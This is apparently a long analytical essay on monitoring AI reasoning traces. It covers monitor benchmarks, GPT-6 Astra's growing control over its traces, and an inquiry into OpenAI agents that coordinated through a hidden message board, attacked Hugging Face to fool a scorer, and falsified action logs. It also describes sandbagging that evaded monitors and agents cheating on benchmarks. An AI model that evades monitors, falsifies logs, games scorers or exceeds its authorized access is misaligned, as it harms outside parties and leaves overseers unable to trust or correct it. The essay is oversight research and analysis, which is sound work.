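Yan and colleagues built OwlSight by training a small open-weight model (4 billion parameters) to answer whatever monitoring question the user writes into the prompt. They tested it on 15,971 traces covering 11 kinds of behaviour, and asked most questions in a narrow and a broad version. For example, a narrow question might be whether a claim about what "leading scientists" believe moved the monitored model toward answer B, and the broad version would be whether that model gave in to outside pressure.

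OwlSight averaged 69.6 on the narrow questions and 66.8 on the broad ones. The best general-purpose model, Qwen3.8-Flash, scored 68.3 and 55.1, and the best of four models built to detect unsafe content scored 48.8 and 40.8. OwlSight's training therefore helped mainly on the broad questions. On one set of science questions with planted hints, Qwen3.8-Flash scored 99.5 when the monitoring question named the hint and 27.6 when it did not, while OwlSight scored 100 both times. Owners often can't name the problem in advance, so the broad scores are probably the better guide to everyday use.

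Monitors have a serious weakness in detecting reward hacking, the behaviour in Baker's experiment, that is hidden in the averages. OwlSight scored 18 on the narrow questions and 41 on the broad ones, and none of the nine monitors in the main comparison exceeded 58 on either. A score below 25 means that a monitor misses most of the cheating or raises a great many false alarms. It isn't necessarily worse than a coin toss, since a monitor that flags very little but is usually right can score that low.

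For several behaviours, including privacy leaks and hallucination, the correct answers used to score OwlSight came from annotations of the traces themselves. A high score on these behaviours shows that OwlSight's output matches the annotations, but it can't show that OwlSight would detect an influence the trace omits, such as the patient's sex in the thyroid diagnoses.

Yan and colleagues also had a model reword the traces to make the telltale cues less explicit. The average score on narrow questions fell only from 69.6 to 63.5, but the score for sycophancy, which includes giving in to a user's opinion, fell from 75 to 34. The model reworded the traces after the agents had finished, so the test doesn't show what happens when an agent shapes its own trace as it works.

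### Models that could not control their traces

In March 2026 the evidence suggested that models could barely control their traces. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines an ordinary problem with an instruction about the trace, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a certain word. Controllability is the share of traces that follow the instruction.

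In *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026), Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues tested whether 13 models could follow instructions about their reasoning traces. None complied more than 15.4% of the time, and the lowest rate was 0.1%. Models often wrote that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to reason about genetics without using the word "chromosome". It followed instructions of that kind 5% of the time. Models in general followed instructions much better in their answers than in their traces.

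Larger models had somewhat more control, and telling models that someone was monitoring them raised it only slightly. Longer reasoning reduced control, and so did more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results. One open model's score fell by more than a factor of ten over the course of such training. These reductions were encouraging, because developers were making reasoning models more capable largely by giving them more reinforcement learning and more time to think.

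OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at that point. It acknowledged that writing in lowercase is only a stand-in for hiding a plan, and nobody understood why control was so low or whether it would stay that way. The company promised to report controllability in the system cards of future frontier models, to give early warning of a change.

### GPT-6 Astra

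A warning sign appeared six months later. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction about its reasoning in 1.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. In one of OpenAI's examples, the models were asked which official had a certain nickname and told to think about anything else. GPT-5.5 and Sol expressed concern about the instruction, then discussed the question anyway. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then gave the correct answer. Astra's control over its reasoning also increased during reinforcement learning, whereas control had decreased in the March results.

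Recalling a nickname takes no written reasoning, so that example isn't alarming in itself. It becomes more worrying alongside AISI's finding that Astra can do much harder work than Sol without any trace. The system card includes the following results:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens that followed an instruction about the trace | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Traces that followed such an instruction in AISI's own test | 48% | 93% |
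| Length of maths problem, in human working time, that the model solves half the time without a trace (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Sandbagged answers that a trace-only monitor caught after researchers told the model to evade it | Nearly 100% | Under 11% |
| Coding tasks flagged as serious, out of 54,218 in a simulation | 73 | 34 |

AISI warns that the 30.9-minute figure may be too high because Astra might have seen some of the maths problems in training. It also found that control still drops substantially as the reasoning gets longer.

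In OpenAI's ordinary tests, where nobody encouraged Astra to hide anything, monitors that read only the trace still did worse on Astra than on Sol across most trace lengths. This was mainly because Astra wrote shorter traces, some of them empty or nearly empty. Most of the gap closed when Astra wrote more.

Some of the gap remained at any length. In a test on health questions, adding a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its traces looked independent of that opinion, much as in the hint experiments. In a coding test, Sol tended to write openly that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described the same sort of workaround as ordinary code organisation. This makes monitoring harder, though OpenAI doesn't take it as proof of deliberate concealment.

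Action-only monitors did better on Astra than on Sol, partly because Astra's final answers more often mentioned the hints that had influenced them. This didn't make up for the losses in the trace, so monitors with the full record still did worse on Astra at most lengths.

### Telling the model to evade

OpenAI also told Astra to misbehave without getting caught. In a reconstruction of the company's own systems, the model had to finish a normal coding task and secretly carry out sabotage, such as disabling a monitor. Astra evaded trace-only monitors much more often than Sol did, but it almost never evaded a specialised monitor with the full record. The monitoring system that OpenAI uses did less well, because it sometimes gave the sabotage too low a priority to page the security team. In a separate test where the model had to escape from a sandbox, no attempt got past a monitor with the full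 record.

Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, was the exception. Astra and Sol both lowered their scores on a test of dangerous knowledge when researchers asked them to. When the researchers also told Astra to avoid detection, the trace-only monitor caught under 11% of its deliberately wrong answers, and none on a software test. The first layer of OpenAI's working system, which had the full record, caught almost no sandbagging by either model on the knowledge test. OpenAI writes that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably."

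This affects release decisions, because developers and government institutes judge how dangerous a model is largely by testing what it can do, and those tests are reliable only if the model performs as well as it can. OwlSight's score of 97 for sandbagging provides little reassurance, because that test used traces from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025.

Astra failed to hide long calculations. OpenAI gave it maths problems that took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and told it to work on them secretly during a programming task. It could solve them, but a monitor with the full record always detected the hidden work. OpenAI infers that evasion may be largely limited to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning.

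That inference is too reassuring. The monitor was set to look for irrelevant maths, and in this test the forbidden part of the task was the part that needed the trace. Bürger and colleagues' coding agent, by contrast, needs its trace to understand a hard task but can then cheat in a single step. Such an agent could write a long trace that shows no sign of cheating.

### OpenAI's reasons for releasing Astra

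OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model on 3 September, lists the fall in monitorability among the most important facts about the launch. But it says the findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions in the first place.

The reply that the model was told to evade monitoring applies to the sabotage and sandbagging results, but results on the ordinary tests also got worse. In a case between these two, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy server and, in some runs, mentioned that a monitor was reading its trace. The trace-only monitor caught every successful attack in the runs without the mention, but substantially fewer in the runs with it. Some of the attacks in those runs came with no trace at all, although nobody had told the model to hide. A monitor with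 the full record still caught every successful attack. OpenAI has announced that it monitors Astra's work, so later models may well learn from their training text to expect a monitor.

Decent evidence supports the claim that Astra behaves better than Sol. When OpenAI replayed past coding tasks with both models, its monitor flagged about half as many serious actions by Astra. Part of that drop could be because the monitor missed more of them, since Astra's records reveal less. But serious actions include deleting data and uploading sensitive files, which a monitor can detect from the actions themselves, so missed cases probably don't explain the whole drop. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol.

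AISI got less favorable results when it gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In its traces, Astra also frequently considered whether its surroundings were simulated. AISI couldn't tell how much this affected Astra's actions. For a similar reason, Apollo didn't think its own low figures were substantial evidence either way.

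So Astra may well be the safer model to use today, even though OpenAI would be less likely to find out if it weren't. With each model that behaves better but reveals less of its reasoning, misbehaviour becomes rarer and harder to detect. OpenAI says it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. It is exploring monitors that read a model's activations, and plans to say more about its approach in the coming months.

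Outsiders see less of a model's reasoning than its developer does. AISI had planned to monitor Astra using the reasoning summaries OpenAI supplies, but up to 80% of them were missing in long simulated hacking runs.

### Recurrent depth

In the week of the release, The Information, a technology news site, reported that Astra uses a design called recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer. An ordinary model has to write a token before a result can return to its lower layers, but with recurrent depth a block of layers takes its own output as input several times before the model writes a token (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*).

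Suppose an ordinary model can do two steps of a calculation between one written token and the next. In a six-step calculation, it then has to write something down after the second and fourth steps. If looping through its layers let the model do all six steps before writing a token, it could write only the answer. This looping, called recurrent depth, therefore weakens Korbak and colleagues' case for monitoring, which depends on long reasoning having to pass through the trace.

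Looped models are attractive because they can lower computing costs. Kahn reports studies in which they matched ordinary models with 50% to 90% less computing power. They also hide part of their reasoning, which makes them harder for competitors to copy by distillation and gives companies that sell closed models a second reason to adopt them.

OpenAI has confirmed little. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, and several colleagues accused The Information of causing undue alarm. They said OpenAI had limited its use of the design to keep the reasoning legible, which amounts to admitting some use. Pachocki wrote on X that the depth of computation in Astra was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Astra still writes traces, and AISI could generally follow them, though it found them more compressed than Sol's, with more unclear phrases.

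In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that changes in architecture don't explain the rise in controllability. It found that controllability has risen together with the ability to work without a trace. Recurrent depth could still contribute, because extra passes through the layers are an obvious way to give a model more of that ability. OpenAI could settle much of the question by training two otherwise similar models, one with recurrent depth and one without, and publishing the comparison.

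Some critics objected to the design. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Several experts in Kahn's article worried less about Astra than about a competitor copying the design, looping the block many more times and ending up with a model whose reasoning nobody can read. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide monitorability standard with careful technical specifications.

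A standard could limit how much computation a model does between written tokens. This rule would be fairly easy to state but might not be enough. Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. If he is right, a model could stay within the limit and still write traces that reveal very little, so the standard would also need minimum results on tests like Guan's and some protection against a model that sandbags those tests as well. OpenAI found that Astra could make itself look less monitorable on request, but not more.

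Outsiders could check the limit on computation in an open-weight model themselves, because anyone who runs the model has to know how its layers connect. With a closed model, they would need the company to give an auditor access. The public learned about Astra's recurrent depth from a press report.

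## What people found when they read agents' records

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers read more than a thousand unredacted records of its agents at work, including their raw reasoning. The researchers wanted to know why those agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do and how they might go wrong, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

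The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which it has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. For an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs, the intended method can't work. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered they could leave messages for one another.

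More than 50 agents joined this unsanctioned message board within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 had used it to send over 70,000 messages and files. They assigned each other work, and sometimes persuaded agents with little computing budget left to sacrifice their own tasks in experiments that might help the rest. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

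### Motives in the reasoning

At first the attack looked like an attempt to steal test answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for them. The agents' actions fit this explanation, since they broke in and downloaded private datasets.

The reasoning traces and messages suggested a different main motive. According to Greenblatt's own summary (2026), the agents had found a way to work out the flag for any task within four hours. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. They wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. ("Believed" and "wanted" are shorthand here for what the agents wrote.)

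Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent. The model labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. When it chose one main motive for each agent, it chose understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60% and getting solutions or records for about 30%. The researchers didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives overlap, because another agent's record might also reveal how the scorer worked.

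In fact, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have scored perfectly by submitting the flags they had already worked out. Nobody could have learned this from a list of the agents' commands, and it affects what OpenAI should do to prevent a repeat. Securing the answers better, which would be a sensible response to the July account, would have left most of the agents with the same reason to attack.

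The traces also helped show whether the agents knew they were doing something wrong. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a harmful action alone can't establish that a model is misaligned, because alarming behaviour has usually turned out to have an innocent explanation when studied more closely. An agent that thought the break-in was part of the exercise might run the same commands as one that knew it wasn't.

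Many of the agents in this case knew that the attack went beyond what they were authorized to do. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The researchers searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for this awareness, but in those they found no agent that had decided the attack was an intended part of its task. One agent refused to join. Another, which had done much to start the attack, vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered that social engineering.

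A search of all the transcripts found only a few weak cases of agents thinking about deceiving people, such as a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description. This finding deserves less confidence than the admissions above, because agents might have deceived people more seriously without mentioning it in their traces, or the AI model doing the search might have missed it.

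### False entries in the action log

The agents expected the scorer to read the record of their actions, and at least 20% of them showed clear interest in tampering with it. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, just over 7%, contain falsified tool calls, where the transcript shows a command or a result that doesn't match what the computer did.

All the cases the researchers found were small tests that were easy to spot. In one, a command should have printed "REAL" but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". They found no sign that agents had used the trick to hide a step in the attack or had managed to change earlier entries in their transcripts. But a skilful falsification would be designed to be hard to detect, and the search missed at least one of the crude ones.

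An agent's action log can be false, because the harness can record only the results that come back to it, and those results may be false. People usually trust the log more than the reasoning trace because the harness, not the model, writes it. Monitors that read the full record did best in OpenAI's tests of Astra, but if an agent can falsify its log, they lose much of their advantage over monitors that read only the trace.

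In this incident the traces were, if anything, the more reliable record. A search for agents trying to doctor their reasoning found none, and some agents celebrated in their traces when a falsified command worked. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why the agents left their reasoning alone. One possibility is that OpenAI tries not to train on reasoning traces, so the models had not learned to take readers into account. If so, that is a good reason to continue the policy. But it would be unwise to rely on agents leaving their traces alone, now that Astra can shape its own trace much better than Sol could.

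Comparing the log with a record the agent can't reach is safer. Hugging Face's servers kept a separate log, which the company analysed with GLM-5.2. A false entry in a transcript at OpenAI would not have changed that log, although an agent that had broken deeply enough into the servers might have tampered with it too.

The researchers used the message board to check whether the transcripts OpenAI gave them were complete. Without it, they might never have known how much was missing. By their second visit, they had about 285 transcripts. They picked 100 messages from the board at random, found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and could trace only three of those 15 to an agent in their set. OpenAI repeated the check with more messages and estimated that the set held about 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied a much fuller set. In another random sample of 100 messages,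 the researchers could identify the agent behind 99.

### Six days of reading

OpenAI invited the researchers for two days, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days on site. They discovered only on the third visit that agents had falsified tool calls. If the inquiry had ended after the planned two days, they would have missed the finding that matters most for anyone who relies on action logs.

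Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, far too much for three people to read, so the researchers gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. This used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided free, and produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. The agents overlooked a large amount of data for one graph and made up differences between two sets of transcripts.

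The agents analyzing the records also tended to side with the agent they were reading about. The first analysis of the malicious code change didn't make clear that the change was deceptive. When the researchers asked for a second opinion, another agent suggested that the first analysis might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change. Sol ran the analysis agents and had also run some of the attackers, so the researchers couldn't rule out that it was misleading them deliberately, though they didn't catch it lying.

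A model from another company would have been less likely to share Sol's biases. But the cost of reading transcripts this way is a problem for any plan that depends on volunteers. Even if OpenAI had published all the transcripts, most university groups could not have afforded the analysis.

### Why nobody stopped the agents sooner

Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI says the models were "operating under reduced safeguards" during the tests. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the company had deliberately switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking. The researchers think the classifiers would probably have stopped many of the steps in the attack, but they didn't test this.

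OpenAI also had warnings. Its agents had been using improvised message boards in training since May. On 26 June an agent gained administrator access to an internal system and wrote in its trace that it had found a bulletin board where other agents were helping one another. On 4 July the agents caused so much traffic that the system failed. OpenAI began a security investigation the next day, paused some tests, worked on the weakness and switched to a fresh copy of the system, which erased the messages. It approved a restart on 7 July. Less than a day after the new agents started, some were exchanging messages again.

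Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's technical report as showing that the company missed warning signs and failed to act on them. Given these dates, the failure to act looks more serious to me. By 5 July people at OpenAI were investigating and could have stopped the tests. They repaired the software, but the agents they then launched still had impossible tasks and a reason to cheat.

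The researchers don't say whether any monitor was reading the traces during the attack, but the traces contained plenty for one to find. One agent that discovered the board wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", which even a crude monitor should flag. Between three and six agents considered telling a human about the cheating or the attack, but none tried, and one noted that it had no user to tell. Giving agents a way to report trouble would be easy, but it might not have helped much here because so few thought of reporting anything.

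Hugging Face detected the attack on its own and shut the agents out on 13 July. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

### OpenAI's control of the inquiry

OpenAI chose the period the inquiry covered, 26 June to 13 July. The researchers agreed to answer seven questions, including one that OpenAI asked them to add, on whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the behaviour. The company could remove any non-public information from their report. It allowed them to quote 30 passages of raw reasoning, although their private version had more than 100, and they had to paraphrase some of the rest. They accepted free computing but no payment, and they say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it.

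Critics replied that this was not an independent investigation. A company that sets the questions, edits the answers and decides whom to invite after the next incident has a lot of influence, even if it behaves well. Some wanted the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have, which doesn't depend on the airline's goodwill. Others thought the researchers should have withdrawn when they learned that the agents had been coordinating before the main study period.

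The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that knowing this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their findings and think OpenAI set a strong precedent by sharing so much while its own investigation was still going on.

I think the critics are right that "independent" is too strong. The findings still seem credible, because OpenAI had little reason to want some of them published, such as the restart three days after the outage. The greater risk comes from the limits of the agreement, which did not let the researchers investigate how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or what the agents did inside OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

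METR had published its own proposals for such inquiries on 28 July, the day before it reached the agreement with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* explains that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers either leading the work or reviewing it. The inquiry at OpenAI met only some of METR's requests:

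| What METR wants investigators to have | What Wijk and colleagues had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the means to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, with a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board from 7 to 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
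| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

METR accepts that a narrower first inquiry can establish basic facts quickly, and this one did. But a full investigation would also have to test whether the developer's remedies address the cause. Other developers need such investigations too, since METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

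### Cheating in public logs

Researchers without an invitation can still learn a lot from the logs people publish with benchmark results. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding test, consists of 500 real bugs from open-source projects. An agent receives a project's code from before the repair and has to fix the bug. In September 2025, researchers at Meta pointed out that the test copies also contained the projects' later history, including some of the repairs. They posted a handful of runs in which agents, including some using Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-Coder, had looked up that history.

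Judged by scores alone, those runs would have counted as ordinary successes. The test's maintainers acknowledged the loophole and began closing it, though they thought it had affected only a small share of runs. The examples proved that agents could cheat this way, but there were far too few to show how often they did.

A larger study, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), came from Princeton University the following month. The researchers ran agents 21,730 times across nine models and nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000, and used language models to help search the logs for odd behaviour. Some agents had looked for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task, and some had used the wrong credit card when booking flights. The researchers also found that one agent's harness contained examples from the test itself, which made its scores unreliable.

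Those agents were already looking for a shortcut on Hugging Face nine months before the attack, though searching a public website for answers is much less serious than breaking into it. The Princeton group also published its logs, about 2.5 billion tokens, so others can look for things it missed. Outsiders can't examine the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack, which remain at OpenAI.

These public logs come from tests, where a correct answer exists and a shortcut is fairly easy to recognise. Logs of agents doing real work would be more useful for oversight, but they contain private emails, customer records and passwords, so few people could publish them.

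### What ordinary users notice

Someone who uses an agent to book a flight may read its reasoning for a few seconds or not at all. Experiments with such users suggest that seeing a model's reasons often makes them trust it more without making them much better at spotting its mistakes.

Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people questions to answer with a language model's help. People relied more on the model's responses when they included an explanation, whether the responses were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong responses when the model also provided sources, or when its explanation was inconsistent. These explanations were written for the user, so raw reasoning traces, which include hesitations and dead ends, might have a different effect.

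*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) came closer to how people use agents. In the study, 248 people supervised simulated agents on six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying with a credit card. The agent presented a plan before it acted, and some users could correct the plan or step in as the agent carried it out. Their involvement could help, but users easily put too much trust in plans that only looked plausible.

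People also seem to be poor at working out how one part of a trace affects another. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) changed earlier steps in a trace to measure which ones influenced a later step, then asked people to identify the influential one. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They might still have been able to find a wrong sum or a false statement, which is an easier task.

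People can find such errors fairly well when asked to look for them. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou et al., 2025), 125 people checked a model's step-by-step solutions. Those who saw ordinary written reasoning detected 73.5% of the errors, and those who could step through it as an interactive diagram detected 85.6%. But the experiment had no group that saw no reasoning, so we can't tell how much seeing it helped. The participants also knew they were there to look for errors, whereas someone using an agent to book a flight is mostly concerned with getting the ticket.

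None of the four experiments measured whether people supervising a real agent catch more of its mistakes when they can read its raw trace. A fairly simple study could test this by showing one group the trace and the action log and another group only the log. Until someone runs it, developers have little basis for claiming that a visible trace protects ordinary users, particularly if most of them approve an agent's requests by default, as Mozilla found.

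### From disclosure to oversight

Hugging Face stopped the attack on its systems without access to the agents' reasoning, because it had its own logs, people who noticed that something was wrong, and the power to cut off access. Wijk and colleagues had the reasoning and could explain the attack much better, but their report came out six weeks after the attack ended. Only OpenAI could have read the reasoning traces in June or early July and stopped the tests until it understood why the agents were cooperating.

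The other cases also depended on who read the records and what they could do next. The maintainers of SWE-bench could change the test once someone showed them the runs. The Princeton researchers could discount misleading scores. A person using an agent usually has the authority to stop it, but lacks the time to study its record and often has nothing to compare it with. Kim's experiment suggests that a second source helps here too, since people were less likely to accept a wrong answer when they could see its claimed source. For someone booking a flight, the airline's confirmation and the card statement would probably help more than another page of the agent's reasoning.

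## Whether developers should publish raw reasoning

OpenAI has hidden raw reasoning from customers of its hosted models since September 2024, when it announced its first reasoning model, o1. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model, R1, and let everyone read the model's reasoning. OpenAI made an exception after the Hugging Face attack, when it let METR and Redwood Research read its agents' raw reasoning.

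### The o1 and R1 precedents

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) lists three considerations behind the decision to hide o1's traces: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the model. OpenAI hoped one day to monitor traces for signs that a model was manipulating its user. For this to work, it wrote, "we cannot train any policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought." But a trace without such training might contain things the company didn't want customers to read, so it showed customers a model-written summary instead.

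OpenAI admitted that hiding o1's raw reasoning had disadvantages, and said it tried to make up for some of them by teaching the model to repeat useful ideas in its answers. OpenAI also published o1-preview's reasoning on several problems of its own choosing.

According to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), a post from the Social Science Research Council, customers who used o1 through its API, the interface that lets their own software call the model, at first didn't receive even the summary, although they paid for every token of reasoning. Willison called this a frustrating detail in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

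DeepSeek (2025) announced R1 on 20 January 2025 and claimed it performed as well as o1. It published the weights under the permissive MIT licence and allowed people to train other models on R1's outputs. DeepSeek told API customers they could "view, display, and distill" the chain of thought. The visible reasoning was very popular and, according to the Social Science Research Council post, put pressure on Western companies to show theirs.

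DeepSeek, however, had less reason than OpenAI to hide its model's raw reasoning. It released R1's weights, so anyone with enough hardware could have produced the traces anyway. OpenAI kept its weights private, so hiding the traces could protect its competitive advantage.

### What developers show now

Articles on this subject go out of date quickly. The Social Science Research Council post from June 2025 calls Anthropic the most transparent developer because it showed its models' full reasoning, but Anthropic no longer does this. The table below therefore uses the developers' own API documentation from the second half of 2026: guides by OpenAI and Google, Anthropic's *Thinking*, DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* and Moonshot AI's *Thinking Models*.

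| Developer and model | Does the API return the reasoning trace? | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | No | A summary on request, sometimes only after OpenAI has verified the customer's organisation |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 | No | A summary on request, written by a different model; otherwise an empty field |
| Google, Gemini 3.8 Flash | No | A summary on request |
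| DeepSeek, V4 | Yes | The trace, in a separate field from the answer |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K3 | Yes | The trace, in a separate field, though another version of the guide says only that the API "may" return it |

The three American companies also send back an encrypted copy of the reasoning. The customer can't read it but returns it with the next request, so the model can continue where it stopped. All three charge for the full reasoning, including the part customers never see.

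Anthropic has gradually shown customers less of its models' reasoning. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning and that the Claude 4 models return a summary. From Claude Opus 4.7 onward, customers get the summary only if they ask for it. Anthropic says that summarising the reasoning prevents misuse, and that leaving out the summary lets the answer start arriving sooner.

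Users who see only a summary of a model's reasoning cannot check whether it matches the raw reasoning. In OpenAI's own example, a customer asks for the capital of France. The summary describes Paris as known for its history, art and culture, and suggests adding a hint of that charm, but the answer is one sentence that adds none. The customer cannot tell whether the model considered adding some or the summariser embellished a very short trace.

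Summaries have also been least reliable for agents. According to a reply describing OpenAI's internal view in the developer forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, o3 sometimes omitted the summary, particularly when the request included tools. That was an older model, but AISI also found most of the summaries missing from some long hacking runs with Astra.

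### Pressure to make the trace look acceptable

OpenAI's safety argument for hiding raw traces can be written out like this:

1. A monitor can rely on a trace only if the developer has not trained it to look acceptable.
2. A trace without that training will sometimes contain offensive, dangerous or embarrassing text.
3. A company that shows customers such text will be tempted to train it away.
4. The company should therefore not show customers the raw trace.

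There is good evidence for the first premise, since penalising suspicious reasoning can teach a model to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning. The second is hard to dispute. The third, a prediction about how companies behave, is plausible because an embarrassing trace from a customer-service agent would soon be in the news.

The conclusion still doesn't follow, because the company could clean up the copy it displays without changing the model. Anthropic already does something close to this. A separate model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. The same arrangement would work with a much lighter filter that removed instructions for making a weapon and left everything else word for word. The argument supports a filter and a firm rule against training on traces, but not replacing the whole text with a summary.

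A defender of hiding the trace could reply that companies may relax their rules under commercial pressure, so it is safer to remove the temptation. But hiding the trace also makes it harder for outsiders to notice if the company breaks the rule. The o1 announcement says that OpenAI can't train policy compliance onto the trace, but also that OpenAI found it effective to integrate its policies for model behaviour into the chain of thought. Both statements could be true if OpenAI taught the model to think about the policies but didn't reward or penalise what the trace said about them, though customers can't check this by reading the traces.

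Hiding traces has not been enough to keep them informative. Customers have never been able to read Astra's raw reasoning, yet monitors learn less from it than from Sol's. Visibility alone does not seem to determine how informative traces are either. Anyone can read the traces of the open-weight models in Young's hint experiments, but some of those models acknowledged hints far more often than others. The models differ in many other ways, so a fairer test would be to train two copies of one model, expose only one to customers' complaints about its reasoning, and compare how well monitors do on each.

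### Distillation

The commercial argument against publishing traces is that rivals can use them to train copies. Suppose a company wants its model to get better at fixing software. It sends thousands of bug reports to a stronger model, collects the replies, and trains its own model to imitate them. Patches alone provide only the right answers, while traces also show which files the stronger model opened first, which explanations it rejected and how it checked its work. If a patch is 50 tokens long and its trace is 5,000 (invented but plausible figures), including the trace provides about a hundred times as much text to imitate per example.

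DeepSeek showed how well distillation can work when it released R1 and, on the same day, six smaller models distilled from it. DeepSeek claimed that the two largest, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, performed as well as OpenAI's o1-mini.

OpenAI later accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models to make R1. If that is true, it weakens the case for secrecy, because OpenAI was already hiding o1's raw traces. A rival can learn a lot from answers alone, so withholding the trace makes copying slower and more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

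By 2026 the companies were protecting even the encrypted copies of their models' reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes industrial-scale distillation through thousands of fake accounts, and reports that there was a well-known way to make Claude reveal encrypted reasoning. Anthropic's API now checks that customers return the reasoning in its original context. The check applies to every account using Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but for several slightly older models it applies only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026. Some of Anthropic's models may also refuse requests to write out their reasoning in the answer. OpenAI discards earlier reasoning when a customer switches to a less capable model or another organisation, and describes this as a safeguard against distillation.

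Honest customers bear some of the burden. Agent developers often shorten or rewrite the earlier part of a long conversation, and this now causes an error unless they change their software or let the API drop the reasoning. A model that has lost its earlier reasoning may use many more tokens, which the customer pays for.

Distillation is ordinary practice, as people usually point out in reply to the accusations. Companies distil their own large models to make cheap ones, DeepSeek invites others to distil its models, and even OpenAI signed the July 2026 letter that defended the technique. Anthropic's complaint is about people who use fake accounts and break its terms, which can be a breach of contract even when the technique is normal. It is harder to decide whether a company should be able to forbid customers to learn from text they have paid for, and people who agree about the fake accounts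 can still disagree about that.

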